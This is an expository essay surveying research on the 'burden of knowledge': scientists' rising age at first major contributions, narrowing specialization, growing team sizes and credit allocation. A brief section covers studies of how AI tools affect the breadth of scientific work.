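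To check whether older knowledge had lost value more generally, Jones and Weinberg measured the age of the references in each field's 100 most-cited papers from each year. Relative to other sciences, the references in physics papers were newest around 1935, close to the peak in discoveries by young physicists. Established physicists had also turned to newer work, so the change was not only due to young physicists replacing older ones.

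Physics also became more theoretical in these years, which may explain some of the change. Across all three fields, theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they did their prize-winning work, after controlling for age at doctorate. The share of physics prizes with an important theoretical component peaked at 46 percent in 1933. But the age at which physicists did this work fell and then rose among both theorists and experimenters, so the growth of theory can't be the whole explanation.

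It is harder to rule out that quantum mechanics suddenly made many good problems solvable. Newcomers may have been quicker to take up these problems than older colleagues with established research programmes, whether or not they had less to learn. If they did have less to learn, they should have finished their doctorates younger. Early doctorates did become more common and then rarer, peaking around 1911, but the margin of error on that date runs from 1886 to 1936. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have identified the cause.

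Thomas Kuhn argued that science advances through revolutions that overturn its basic theories. Jones noted in his earlier study that if accumulated knowledge is a burden, this view is the more hopeful one, because revolutions can lighten that burden. Scientists tend to find it pessimistic, however, because it implies that their present theories are wrong. The physicists of the 1920s fit Jones's point well, but within a few decades their successors were again starting to do prize-winning work later.

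### What longer schooling explains

If newcomers have more to learn, some of the delay should appear in their formal education. Jones found that laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years per century, around half the delay in his model. He also cites a 1990 National Research Council study that found that ordinary scientists' age at doctorate rose in every major field between 1967 and 1986, because students were spending longer in their programmes. Another study found that doctorates and the temporary research posts that follow them had been getting longer in the life sciences since the 1960s.

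The link between a late doctorate and late prize-winning work is weak, however. Among the laureates Jones and Weinberg studied, those who finished the degree a year later did their prize-winning work only 0.3 years later on average. At that rate, the four-year rise in the age at doctorate would delay prize-winning work by just over a year. Comparing individuals may understate the delay when a whole generation studies for longer, since someone who finished late for personal reasons could catch up afterwards. Still, the figure is evidence against the idea that every extra year of schooling delays the rest of a career by a year.

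Nor is it obvious why researchers would agree to study for longer, given that it leaves them fewer years for research. Jones models this choice. Suppose someone studies until age E and then does research until age T. Their lifetime output is

f(E) × (ability added up over the years from E to T)

where f(E) is how productive their education makes them. Another year of study raises f but uses up a year of research. The best time to stop is when the percentage gain in f from one more year equals the percentage of remaining lifetime ability which that year would use up.

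The condition involves only percentages, so if a discovery made all education three times as useful, researchers would gain nothing by studying longer. Each year of research they gave up would be three times as valuable too. Jones therefore argues that better or worse research opportunities can't by themselves explain the delay. In his model of inventors' careers, by contrast, education costs money, and more valuable ideas do justify more of it.

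Growth in foundational knowledge can make scientists start research later. As a simple illustration, suppose a scientist who starts research at age E produces E − k units of output a year until age 50 and none afterward, where k is the age at which study begins to improve someone's research. Lifetime output is then (E − k) × (50 − E), which is highest when E is halfway between k and 50. If k is 12, the best age to start research is 31. If four more years of basics raise k to 16, the best age is 33. The four extra years of study therefore delay the start of research by two years, and lifetime output falls by a fifth.

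But adding four productive years to the end of a career would also raise the best starting age from 31 to 33, even if there were no more to learn. Jones thinks this effect is small in reality, because people produce few important ideas in their last working years and care less about the distant future. That is plausible for his laureates. Still, a later start is better evidence of a heavier burden when the productive part of a career has not grown longer, and his estimates of whether it has are the hardest to trust.

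### First papers in mathematics and economics

Data from mathematics come closer to measuring age at first contribution. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. They found that the average age at first publication in one of these journals rose significantly. Over time, single-author papers also cited more earlier work, and papers in general had more authors.

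Birth dates are much harder to find than papers, but Brendel's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Die Last des Wissens*, gives an idea of the size of the trend, using 840 mathematicians who published their first article between the ages of 25 and 45. Their average age at first article was 28.3 in 1950, in the low thirties during the 1960s, and 33 to 35 in 2012 and 2013. The average rose by about one year per decade from 1950, or 0.8 years per decade from 1960. This is somewhat faster than the rise in inventors' age at first patent, and it covers a much longer period.

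Mathematicians whose first paper had more authors tended to publish it later, by about 1.2 years for each additional author. One might expect coauthors to speed up a debut by supplying some of the missing knowledge, but Brendel suggests that larger teams may take on harder problems, which take longer to solve.

Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, report that economists also publish their first articles later. Among 2,656 economists with known birth years, age at first article rose by about half a year per decade between 1970 and 2014, after controlling for journal, specialty and employer. In nine of the most prestigious journals, it rose twice as fast. Brendel attributes the faster rise to stiffer competition and higher standards at those journals, and thinks young economists may publish elsewhere first.

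If competition can add half a year per decade in economics, it could account for much of the trend in mathematics, where the data also come from prominent journals. The number of mathematicians hoping to publish in these journals has probably grown faster than the number of pages. A later first article in a leading journal may therefore mean that people take longer to reach the frontier, or that they reach it at the same age and then wait longer for an editor to accept their work. Age at first article in any journal is a better measure, and in economics it rose more slowly than age at first article in a leading journal.

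### Prizes, credit and the queue for grants

The way prize committees choose winners could also produce such a trend. They may have come to favour lifetime achievement, and because they give the prize only to the living, longer lives could have helped people who made their discoveries late. Jones replies that the trend is much the same among the inventors in the almanacs, who did not have to live long enough for a committee to choose them. He adds that either change should have increased the number of late discoveries, whereas in his model the shift occurs at the start of careers. The data on inventors address the survival problem well, but the argument about timing is weaker because the late part of his curve is so uncertain.

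Who gets the credit may be a more serious problem. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, write that the head of a chemistry laboratory raises the money, directs the projects and puts their name on every paper, while a student or junior researcher does most of the daily work. If discoveries increasingly come from laboratories like this, and prizes go to the people in charge, then a 28-year-old's discovery will be recorded as a 50-year-old's. In Jones's model, this would appear as a later start. The almanacs wouldn't help, since their compilers may also name the person in charge.

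Credit of this kind should matter less for theorists, who can often work without a laboratory. Yet theoretical physicists, like experimenters, made their major contributions at older ages after the 1930s. Jones also mentions, without giving figures, that economics laureates' ages at doctorate and at great achievement both rose substantially. These two groups are probably the best reason to think that the trend among laureates is more than a change in who gets the credit.

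Another possible explanation is that young scientists are ready to do independent research but cannot get the money, though this does not easily account for the delay in mathematics and economics. Researchers in those fields rarely need expensive equipment, yet they are also publishing their first papers later. Funding could still explain some of the delay in biology, where waiting for a grant would have the same effect as a longer education. The average age of people receiving grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 39 in 1981 to 51 in 2008, although this figure includes established scientists renewing their funding. Nintil's *age and science*, an essay on a research blog, says that first grants are coming later too, and considers bias against younger applicants as a possible reason.

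### Starting later and growing old in the job

The rising age of working scientists is a poor sign of the burden of knowledge, although commentators often cite it as one. A profession can age even if everyone joins it at the same age as before. In US chemistry departments, the mean age of faculty rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Fons-Rosen and colleagues worked out these chemists' ages from a directory that listed their years of birth, then modeled what would have happened if people had continued to join at the same ages as in 1960.

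Later entry accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the ageing, or about three of the fourteen years. Changes in hiring account for half. In the 1960s, when Cold War research money was arriving and the baby boomers were going to college, departments hired three people for each one who retired. Hiring then slowed, and this large group grew old together. Later retirement accounts for most of the rest. It became easier in 1994, when US universities lost the right to impose a retirement age.

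Even the three years may not all be due to learning. The directory records when someone joined a faculty, and with fewer openings per candidate, people who were ready for a post could have waited longer for one. But the hiring slowdown does not remove the evidence of a later start. Chemists did join faculties later, and Jones's census model already roughly adjusts for the changing ages of scientists and engineers.

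The distinction matters because scientists' work changes as they age, regardless of how old they were when they started. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study by Haochuan Cui and colleagues of 12.5 million scholars who each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. The researchers looked at two kinds of creativity over a career. They considered a paper novel if it combined earlier work in new ways, and disruptive if later papers cited it instead of its sources.

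Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that scientists' papers became more novel but less disruptive as their careers went on. The average age of the papers they cited also rose by about a month for each year they aged, and the paper a researcher cited most often typically dated from around the start of their own career.

These changes occur within careers, so they cannot show whether people now begin at 23 or 31, but they give another reason for science to become less disruptive. If departments hire fewer young people, the average researcher will be later in their career and less likely to overturn earlier work, even if newcomers have no more to learn than before. Hiring more young people would then help quickly, but if the burden of knowledge has grown, each recruit would still have more to learn.

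Jones and Weinberg used the age of references to measure how much a field depends on established knowledge. Cui and colleagues' results imply that references will get older in any field whose members are ageing, so the return of physicists to older work after the 1930s is weaker evidence of a growing burden than it seemed. The earlier shift toward recent work is stronger evidence for the same reason. When Jones and Weinberg followed individual physicists through their careers, they found that the tendency to cite recent work rose until about 1920, even though scientists usually rely more on what they learned in their youth as they age.

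## Evidence that individual scientists know a narrower range

Jones found that solo inventors changed fields less and less often, which is evidence that people cope with a growing burden of knowledge by specializing in narrower fields. Publication records allow a similar test for more people over a longer period, in this case scientists. These records list what a scientist has written about, which is only a rough guide to what the scientist knows.

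### Three ways to compare two researchers

Suppose Ann and Ben have each written ten papers on three topics. Ann wrote eight on one topic and one on each of the others, while Ben wrote four on one topic and three on each of the others. If breadth means the number of topics, their expertise is equally broad.

Economists often prefer the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the shares. It is 1 for someone who sticks to a single topic and falls as their papers spread across topics. Ann's index is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 and Ben's is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, so Ben looks broader.

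But Ben's topics might be three kinds of kidney disease, while Ann's are kidney disease, bridge design and medieval trade. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, allow for this by giving each pair of topics a distance, d. It is 1/3 for two topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for different subfields of one field, and 1 for different fields. Breadth is then

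B = the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics i and j

where pᵢ is the share of a person's work that is on topic i. This is the average distance between two papers picked at random from someone's record, if the same paper can come up twice. Two of Ben's papers differ in topic 66 percent of the time, but they are never more than 1/3 apart, so his breadth is 0.22. Ann's differ only 34 percent of the time, but the distance is then 1, so hers is 0.34.

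| Measure | Ann | Ben | Who is broader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Herfindahl index (lower is broader) | 0.66 | 0.34 | Ben |
| Breadth with distances (higher is broader) | 0.34 | 0.22 | Ann |

The same formula works for a paper's topics or for the works it cites, and the results can easily move in different directions. For example, a paper on one kidney disease may rely on statistics, chemistry and computing. A team of narrow specialists can also write a paper that none of them could have written alone.

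How specialized a scientist appears also depends on how finely the discipline is divided. Someone who works in two of ten fields might work in three of twenty if every field were split in half. Their share of the discipline would fall from 20 to 15 percent, so they would look more specialized, even though their field count had risen and their work had not changed.

### Mathematicians take longer to reach a third field

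Mathematics has unusually good records for measuring the range of fields a scientist works in. The editors of *Mathematical Reviews*, a database run by the American Mathematical Society, assign every paper to one of 63 fields, and the list has changed little over the decades. The fields include the theoretical parts of physics, economics and computer science. Borjas and Doran, in *The Specialization of Scientists*, used the database to follow 221,843 people who began publishing between 1945 and 2000.

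Scientists who started in the late 1940s published in about 3.8 fields over the next thirty years, while those who started in the late 1970s published in about 2.9, a drop of roughly a quarter. The paper's abstract reports a 40 percent drop between scientists who started in 1945 and those who started in 1975, but that would require the 1945 group to have averaged almost five fields, so the smaller figure seems safer.

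The average mathematician in the 1945–56 cohort took 18 years to reach a third field, while the average one in the 1969–80 cohort took about 30. The delay sounds more dramatic than the drop in breadth because mathematicians add a field only every decade or so, and at that pace being slightly narrower pushes the next field back by many years.

The narrowing remained after adjusting for the number of papers, which matters because people who publish less usually reach fewer fields. The later cohorts also published slightly more. Borjas and Doran had more trouble explaining the narrowing. One possible explanation is Adam Smith's idea that a bigger market lets people specialize. Across 44 countries, mathematicians were narrower where there were more of them, but the relationship is weak, and a fivefold increase in their number predicts a loss of only 0.14 fields. By the paper's counts, the number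 who published in a decade grew more than sevenfold between the 1950s and the 1990s, which would raise the predicted loss to about 0.18 and leave most of the drop of 0.9 unexplained. The burden of knowledge is an obvious candidate for the rest, though Borjas and Doran don't measure it.

The number of fields that mathematicians reached in their first ten years stopped falling around 1990 and has since risen slightly. Borjas and Doran think coauthors may be responsible, because papers with more authors were more likely to be in a field that was new to any one of them. They admit that a mathematician could supply a proof for a paper on fluid mechanics without learning any physics. But people who entered a field with coauthors were more likely to return to it later on their own, so at least some of them had learned something about it.

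Part of the recent rise could come from a change in how papers are classified. In *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics*, Schlenker (2020) notes that dynamical systems had no main code of its own until a revision in 2000. In the leading journals he studied, its share of papers rose from nothing in the mid-1990s to 4.5 percent in the early 2000s, while the share of a group of codes around differential geometry fell from 12.6 to 8.8 percent. These figures suggest that many of the papers moved from that group. If so, anyone who had worked on both sides of the new boundary would look broader after the revision, so the change cannot explain the earlier narrowing.

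### Physicists with a steady number of topics

Evidence from physics seems to contradict the evidence from mathematics. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied physicists who published in the American Physical Society's journals, focusing on the 3,420 who had published at least 50 papers there. They linked any two of a physicist's papers that shared a reference, then used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked papers. They treated each cluster of three or more papers as a topic, rather than using a list of fields.

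Most of these physicists worked on about four topics, and the number hardly differed between those who started in the 1970s and those who started decades earlier. But those who started later switched topics more often from one paper to the next, keeping several going at once, whereas earlier physicists tended to finish with one topic before taking up another.

The steady count is weaker evidence against narrowing than it looks, because the clusters are drawn from each physicist's own papers. One person's four topics might range from nuclear physics to magnetism, while another's might all concern superconductors. If physics has become more finely divided, four topics today could cover much less of it than four did in 1950. Zeng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the society's subject codes, which have a fixed meaning, but only for people who first published after 1985.

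Their result on switching is also a problem for Jones, because how often people switch topics doesn't show how many they cover. Someone who alternates between two topics for thirty years switches constantly but covers only two. Similarly, inventors could have switched less because they worked on each subject for longer at a stretch, and still have covered as many subjects over a career. Borjas and Doran's field counts avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence of narrowing, though for only one discipline.

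### The cost of moving and the reward for staying

Scientists might also narrow their range because research tends to have less impact the further it moves from its authors' previous work, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. The economists who documented it measured this distance by comparing the journals cited. Suppose an author's papers from the last three years cited journals X and Y equally, and the new paper cites Y and Z equally. The citations to X, Y and Z can be written as the lists (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The pivot is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, here 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the mix of journals were unchanged and 1 if every journal were new.

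The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but questions the use of journals in place of fields. It also raises concerns about changing journal preferences, suggests the timing of rewards as another explanation for the pivot penalty, and says the benefits of pivoting deserve more attention.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for changing discipline among applicants to doctoral programmes. Established scientists also lose impact when they move, which could be because they leave their reputation and contacts behind, but applicants have little of either to lose. That makes missing knowledge a more likely cause, and the applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate. But a recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to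 remove about three quarters of the penalty at admission. Such a letter might be evidence of real preparation, or it might just reassure a committee that is suspicious of outsiders. The students who moved were no more likely than others to produce exceptional work, so there is no sign that a few big successes make up for the risk.

Scientists also tend to be cited more when they specialize. De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, followed 29,197 biomedical researchers, each with at least 100 papers, and compared each person's more focused periods with their less focused ones. Papers received about 25 percent more citations when their author was one standard deviation more specialized, and up to 75 percent more early in a career.

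Specialized here means concentrating on a small set of topics, which can span disciplines. Somebody who publishes only on the mathematics of tumour growth would count as a specialist. Specialists can also change topics. In the same data, people who shifted their topics more from one three-year period to the next were cited more afterwards, which seems to contradict the pivot penalty. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that a sudden change hurts the next paper, but that not changing at all hurts over several years.

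The early-career figure probably overstates the benefit of specializing, because the sample includes only people who went on to publish a great deal and leaves out students who concentrated on an unpromising topic and gave up. We also can't tell from citations whether specialists do better because they know more about their topic or because a small community of colleagues knows them. If being known is what helps, young scientists have a reason to specialize even when the frontier is no further away.

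The reward for specializing may also depend on how fast a field is moving. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, compared areas of theoretical mathematics that sped up by different amounts after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Generalists did best where the pace was slow, while specialists gained in the faster areas and became more desirable as collaborators there.

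Teodoridis and colleagues' explanation is that specialists in a slow field gradually exhaust the combinations of what they know, so ideas from elsewhere are valuable. In a fast field, new results keep arriving, and specialists can absorb them sooner. Another disadvantage of specialization is habit. The paper cites a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, in which people solved five puzzles by the same laborious method and then tried others that also had a much easier solution. None of them found the easier solution, but more than 60 percent of a group that had been told to be careful did.

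Borjas and Doran found that mathematicians stopped narrowing at about the time of the Soviet collapse. If a faster pace favours specialists, they might have been expected to narrow more quickly after it. But only some areas of mathematics sped up, and the growth in coauthorship could have hidden a change in what individuals knew.

### Narrower papers by equally broad people

The most recent broad test covers six fields: medicine, engineering, computer science, physics and astronomy, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. In a preprint, Nee and colleagues drew 500 articles per field for each year from 2010 to 2025 from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research whose software labels each article with up to three topics. They applied the distance formula to these articles, to the works cited in a smaller sample of 3,215, and to the earlier publications of 1,316 of the articles' authors,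 chosen at random.

| What they measured | Change in breadth (scale from 0 to 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of a paper, 2010 to 2022 | −0.014 | −0.020 to −0.009 |
| Works cited by a paper, 2010 to 2022 | +0.027 | 0.000 to +0.055 |
| An author's earlier work, 2019–22 compared with 2010–14 | +0.019 | −0.008 to +0.046 |

Papers became slightly narrower, by about 3 percent of the usual level in medicine or engineering, though computer science did not change and the arts and humanities broadened a little. The works that papers cited stayed as varied as before or became slightly more so, but the increase is not statistically significant under a more cautious calculation that groups papers by field and year.

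The breadth of each author's own work matters most for the burden of knowledge, and it did not measurably shrink. The interval allows a fall of at most 0.008, on a measure where the typical author scored about 0.7. Nee and colleagues go further and treat the change as negligible in either direction, but they chose their threshold for "negligible" while checking results they already had.

This challenges the idea that scientists are steadily narrowing, but any narrowing could have gone undetected for several reasons. The two periods are only about eight years apart, so many of the authors belong to the same generation, whereas Borjas and Doran compared people who started thirty years apart. Everyone in the author sample had published at least three works, which excludes newcomers, who should feel the burden most. Teams also grew by more than a third during these years. As with patents, a narrow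 specialist on a varied team can look broad, so people who know less of their field than their predecessors did might still score as high.

The author sample also hints at the value of breadth, which Jones represents as β in his model but does not estimate. For 959 authors, Nee and colleagues compared how well a paper was cited with its author's previous work. Authors with one standard deviation more previous work in the paper's subfield scored about 8 percent higher on a citation scale. With that experience held equal, broader authors scored just 1.8 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If citations reflect the value of ideas, β may be small, and narrowing would then do less harm than Jones feared. But in his model breadth brings inventors more ideas, while this comparison measures how well a single paper is cited and adjusts for how much its author had recently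 published.

### Whether AI tools have changed the pattern

AI tools could plausibly reverse this narrowing, because they make it easier for scientists to work outside their training. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may help scientists find their way through unfamiliar literature, terminology, code and methods.

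Any such effect is hard to see so far. Nee and colleagues used each field's earlier trend to predict how broad papers would be from 2023 to 2025. Papers were narrower than predicted in four fields and broader in two, with no clear difference on average. Subfields that had worked more with AI before 2019 changed no differently from the rest. Individual authors' breadth was 0.033 higher in 2023–25 than in 2010–14. When the comparison used only each person's last ten works, the rise was about half as large and no longer clearly different from zero, so some of it may reflect people publishing more. The preprint also has no information on who used AI.

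The way scientists use AI may explain the lack of a break in the trend. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 84 percent actively used AI, mostly for writing and coding and less for developing new methods or hypotheses. Help with phrasing doesn't move scientists into new fields. Papers also appear long after researchers choose the question, so the records for 2023 and 2024 include much work that began before chatbots were common.

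A separate worry is that scientists who use AI could collectively study a narrower range of questions, even if each of them knows as much as before or more. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They used one language model to identify papers that relied on AI methods and another to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the "knowledge extent" of batches of papers, roughly the diameter of the region each batch covers. It was 4.63 percent smaller for papers using AI than for other papers, and the AI papers clustered in areas with plentiful data.

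This comparison of two groups of papers does not show that science as a whole has contracted by that amount, since only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI. Papers that share any method might also be expected to resemble one another. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly answers this objection. In most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. There was no such gap between papers that reported other methods and papers that reported none. A fairer test would compare AI with one other technique, such as electron microscopy, because all the other methods together will cover a wide range.

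Papers that cluster together can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that adopted AI was more likely than other research to combine existing knowledge in new ways. Both findings can be true if scientists bring a new technique into their field and then mostly apply it to the same few large datasets.

Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is older machine learning, such as software that classifies images, and they call their analysis of recent generative systems preliminary. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) may be better evidence about language models. It applied an AI-use detector to titles and abstracts and measured how far papers lie from the centre of their field. Language model use was at first associated with a wider spread of topics, but in medicine the spread later narrowed.

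## Why research teams have grown and who understands the result

Researchers who each master less of their field need colleagues who know the rest, so Jones's model predicts that teams will grow. Inventors' teams did grow, but his patent data cover only 25 years. Research papers offer a longer record. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) counted how many authors each of 19.9 million papers had, going back to the mid-1950s for the sciences and social sciences and to 1975 for the arts and humanities.

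Papers in science and engineering averaged 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The average rose in 170 of 171 subfields, all but marine engineering. Social scientists, who mostly don't need laboratories, wrote 17.5 percent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote over 90 percent of papers.

| Field | Authors per paper, late 1950s | Authors per paper, 1996–2000 | Team-written share, late 1950s | Team-written share, 1996–2000 |
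|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 | 4.39 | 57% | 87% |
| Physics | 1.72 | 4.05 | 49% | 85% |
| Psychology | 1.47 | 2.57 | 33% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 1.22 | 1.84 | 19% | 57% |
| Economics | 1.10 | 1.71 | 9% | 52% |
| History (from 1975–79) | 1.06 | 1.08 | 5% | 7% |

Teams also came to write the most influential papers. In science and engineering, a team's paper received 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more often written by one person, but by the late 1990s a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach a thousand citations. Self-citation explains little of the teams' advantage.

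Teams have kept growing since. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports an average of four authors per paper in 1991 and around eight in 2024. The median rose only from three to five, so very large collaborations account for some of the growth in the average. In Nee and colleagues' sample, described in the previous section, team size rose 37 percent between 2010 and 2022.

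### Other reasons to add an author

Expensive equipment, rather than the burden of knowledge, might explain why teams have grown, since physicists who share an accelerator will probably share papers too. Wuchty and colleagues doubt that it explains much, because they found team size growing nearly as fast in mathematics, economics and sociology. Their own figures support this less clearly, since the average number of authors per paper rose by 135 percent in physics but by only about 50 percent in mathematics and 24 percent in sociology. Equipment could well account for part of that difference, but it can't explain why the share of mathematics papers written by more than one person rose from a fifth to more than half.

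Working together at a distance has also become easier. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations* covers 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities and reports a 50 percent rise in team size between 1981 and 1999. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, found that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of authorship over three decades. Email must have helped, but teams had been growing since the 1950s. Easier communication and specialization reinforce each other. Someone who needs a rare specialist will often have to look beyond their own university, and will only do so if working with that person is practical.

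Researchers may also be listing more people as authors without collaborating more. Two people who each write one paper a year can add each other as authors and both claim two. Wuchty and colleagues point out that teams grew in fields with very different authorship customs. This is evidence against a change in any one custom, but not against a change that affected every field, such as hiring committees paying more attention to the number of publications. This explanation is the hardest to rule out with author counts, because they don't distinguish people added as a favour from those who earned authorship.

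The growing number of researchers seems to be the least important reason teams have grown. Researchers in a bigger field could divide the work more finely, as Adam Smith would expect. But Wuchty and colleagues estimated that doubling the size of a scientific field goes with only a 2 percent increase in average team size, which would explain about 9 percent of the growth in team size.

### What happened when Soviet mathematics reached the West

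A better test would compare fields where the knowledge frontier moved suddenly with fields where it did not. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to providing one. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work that their Western colleagues hardly knew, and they were much stronger in some subfields than in others. After 1990 that work became available all at once.

*Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) compares team sizes in "Soviet-rich" and "Soviet-poor" subfields of theoretical mathematics before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.3 to 1.8 in the Soviet-rich subfields and from 1.3 to 1.6 in the others. Email, cheaper flights and looser customs about authorship could explain the 0.3 increase common to both groups.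 They can't easily explain the extra 0.2 in the Soviet-rich subfields, because they affected all mathematicians alike. Costly equipment is also an unlikely explanation, since theoretical mathematics requires little of it.

Teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, adds that mathematicians in those subfields increased their citations to Soviet work by more than others did, and became more specialized. The burden of knowledge predicts this combination. Émigré mathematicians joining Western teams doesn't seem to explain the growth, because Agrawal and colleagues found the same effect outside the United States, and it wasn't larger where more Soviet scholars had settled.

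This is probably the best evidence that new knowledge makes teams grow, but it leaves open how much of the long-run growth is due to the burden. Teams were growing in the Soviet-poor subfields too, and the comparison deliberately excludes the effect of whatever caused that growth. A sudden shock may also enlarge teams more than the same amount of knowledge arriving over fifty years. A forty-year-old mathematician in 1992 could not go back to graduate school to learn the Soviet results, so the quickest solution was to find a coauthor who knew them, while students who started later could learn them from the beginning.

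The new results may also have opened up good problems that researchers wanted to solve before their rivals did. That would give them a reason to work together even if each knew enough to work alone. The increase in specialization makes it less likely that this fully explains the growth in teams.

### What larger teams lose

In Jones's model, forming a team costs nothing. In practice, large teams seem to do a different kind of work from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. *The Scientist* reports that small groups tended to produce the most disruptive work in all three categories, and that disruptiveness fell as teams grew.

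But the index also falls when reference lists get longer. Suppose paper P in the earlier example had cited ten more papers, and one of the three later papers that cited P but none of its references had also cited one of those ten. P's score would drop from 0.4 to 0, although the research would be the same. If larger teams write longer reference lists, their papers will look less disruptive for that reason alone.

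Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli raised this kind of objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025). They found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. Wu and colleagues may still be right about small teams, but their finding is too fragile to support a policy of breaking up large ones.

Members of large teams also find it harder to get credit. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (Yang, Ginther and Wu, 2025) examined 683 papers behind Nobel Prizes. The average number of authors rose from 1.5 in the early twentieth century to 4.5 by 2016, but the average number who won the prize stayed at about 1.1. The share of authors who did not win rose from 27 to 76 percent. (These percentages are calculated from the averages. The paper's introduction gives higher ones.) Some increase was unavoidable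 as teams grew, because at most three people can share a Nobel Prize.

For ordinary papers, Yang and colleagues estimated who did the writing by tracing each author's macros. These are shortcuts that authors define for themselves in LaTeX, a typesetting system many scientists use, and tend to reuse for years. One paper by the physicists Huber and Lindner contained 8 macros that only Huber had used before and 40 that only Lindner had used, so the method attributes five sixths of the writing to Lindner. To estimate who receives credit, they used an algorithm that favours authors whose other papers people often cite alongside the one in question.

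In two-person teams, first authors did about as much work as last authors but got 8 percent less credit. In six-person teams, they did 42 percent more work but got 13 percent less credit. Seniority predicted who got the most credit better than doing the most work did.

Macros show who typed the manuscript, but the person who had the idea or ran the experiment may have typed little of it. The credit algorithm favors anyone with many related papers, so its design almost guarantees that senior people do well. It picks out the laureate in 81 percent of Nobel Prize-winning papers with several authors, but prize committees may have the same bias.

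If the pattern is real, it weakens another of Jones's assumptions, that whoever has the idea keeps the income from it. Narrowly trained newcomers need collaborators more than their predecessors did, but they would gain less from collaborating than Jones assumes.

### Teams full of beginners

Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million papers published between 1941 and 2020 and found that those with a larger share of first-time authors were more disruptive. Teams of beginners therefore do well by at least one measure, although we might expect them to do badly if newcomers have more and more to learn. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and at every team size. Papers with many beginners also cited more unusual combinations of journals, and large teams lost much less of their disruptiveness when they included many beginners.

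Kamal and Baten suggest that beginners benefit from not carrying the burden of knowledge, because they are less attached to their field's assumptions. The young physicists of the 1920s would be a good example. The trend over time is also hard to reconcile with Jones's account. If beginners were falling further behind the frontier, their advantage should shrink, but the correlation between beginners and disruption grew from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s.

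Even 0.14 is a weak correlation. Over the whole period it was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in disruption. The paper also reports perfect correlations of 1.0 for some team sizes, but those compare group averages. A team of three has only four possible shares of beginners, so a correlation of 1.0 means only that the four averages rose with the share of beginners.

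A defender of the burden of knowledge could also reply that "beginner" here means someone who hasn't published before, however long they studied. A 31-year-old with a new doctorate counts as a beginner, and so does a 22-year-old. The burden is supposed to delay or prevent first papers, so the data include only people who have already got past it and leave out those who gave up.

The disruption index may also explain part of the result. Beginner-heavy teams tend to cite less popular papers. Kamal and Baten take this as a sign of wider reading, but it also raises the disruption score mechanically. If hardly anyone cites a paper's sources, few later papers can cite them together with the paper, so it will look disruptive however ordinary it is. The unusual combinations of journals don't have this problem and are better evidence of originality. But an unusual combination can come from fresh thinking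 or from not knowing which papers matter, and beginner-heavy papers receive fewer citations overall, although the most disruptive of them tend to be highly cited.

Beginners may well bring something that experienced teams lack, but the data don't show that beginners could manage without training or trained colleagues. A fairer test of the burden of knowledge would compare first-time authors who had studied for different lengths of time.

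### Who knows what a team has found

A team can cover a whole field without any member understanding all of its work. The philosopher John Hardwig drew attention to this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a physics paper with 99 authors as an example. On the usual account, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons to believe it. In a large experiment, each member has only some of those reasons. One physicist understands the detector, another the statistics and a third the theory, and each has to take the others' word for the rest.

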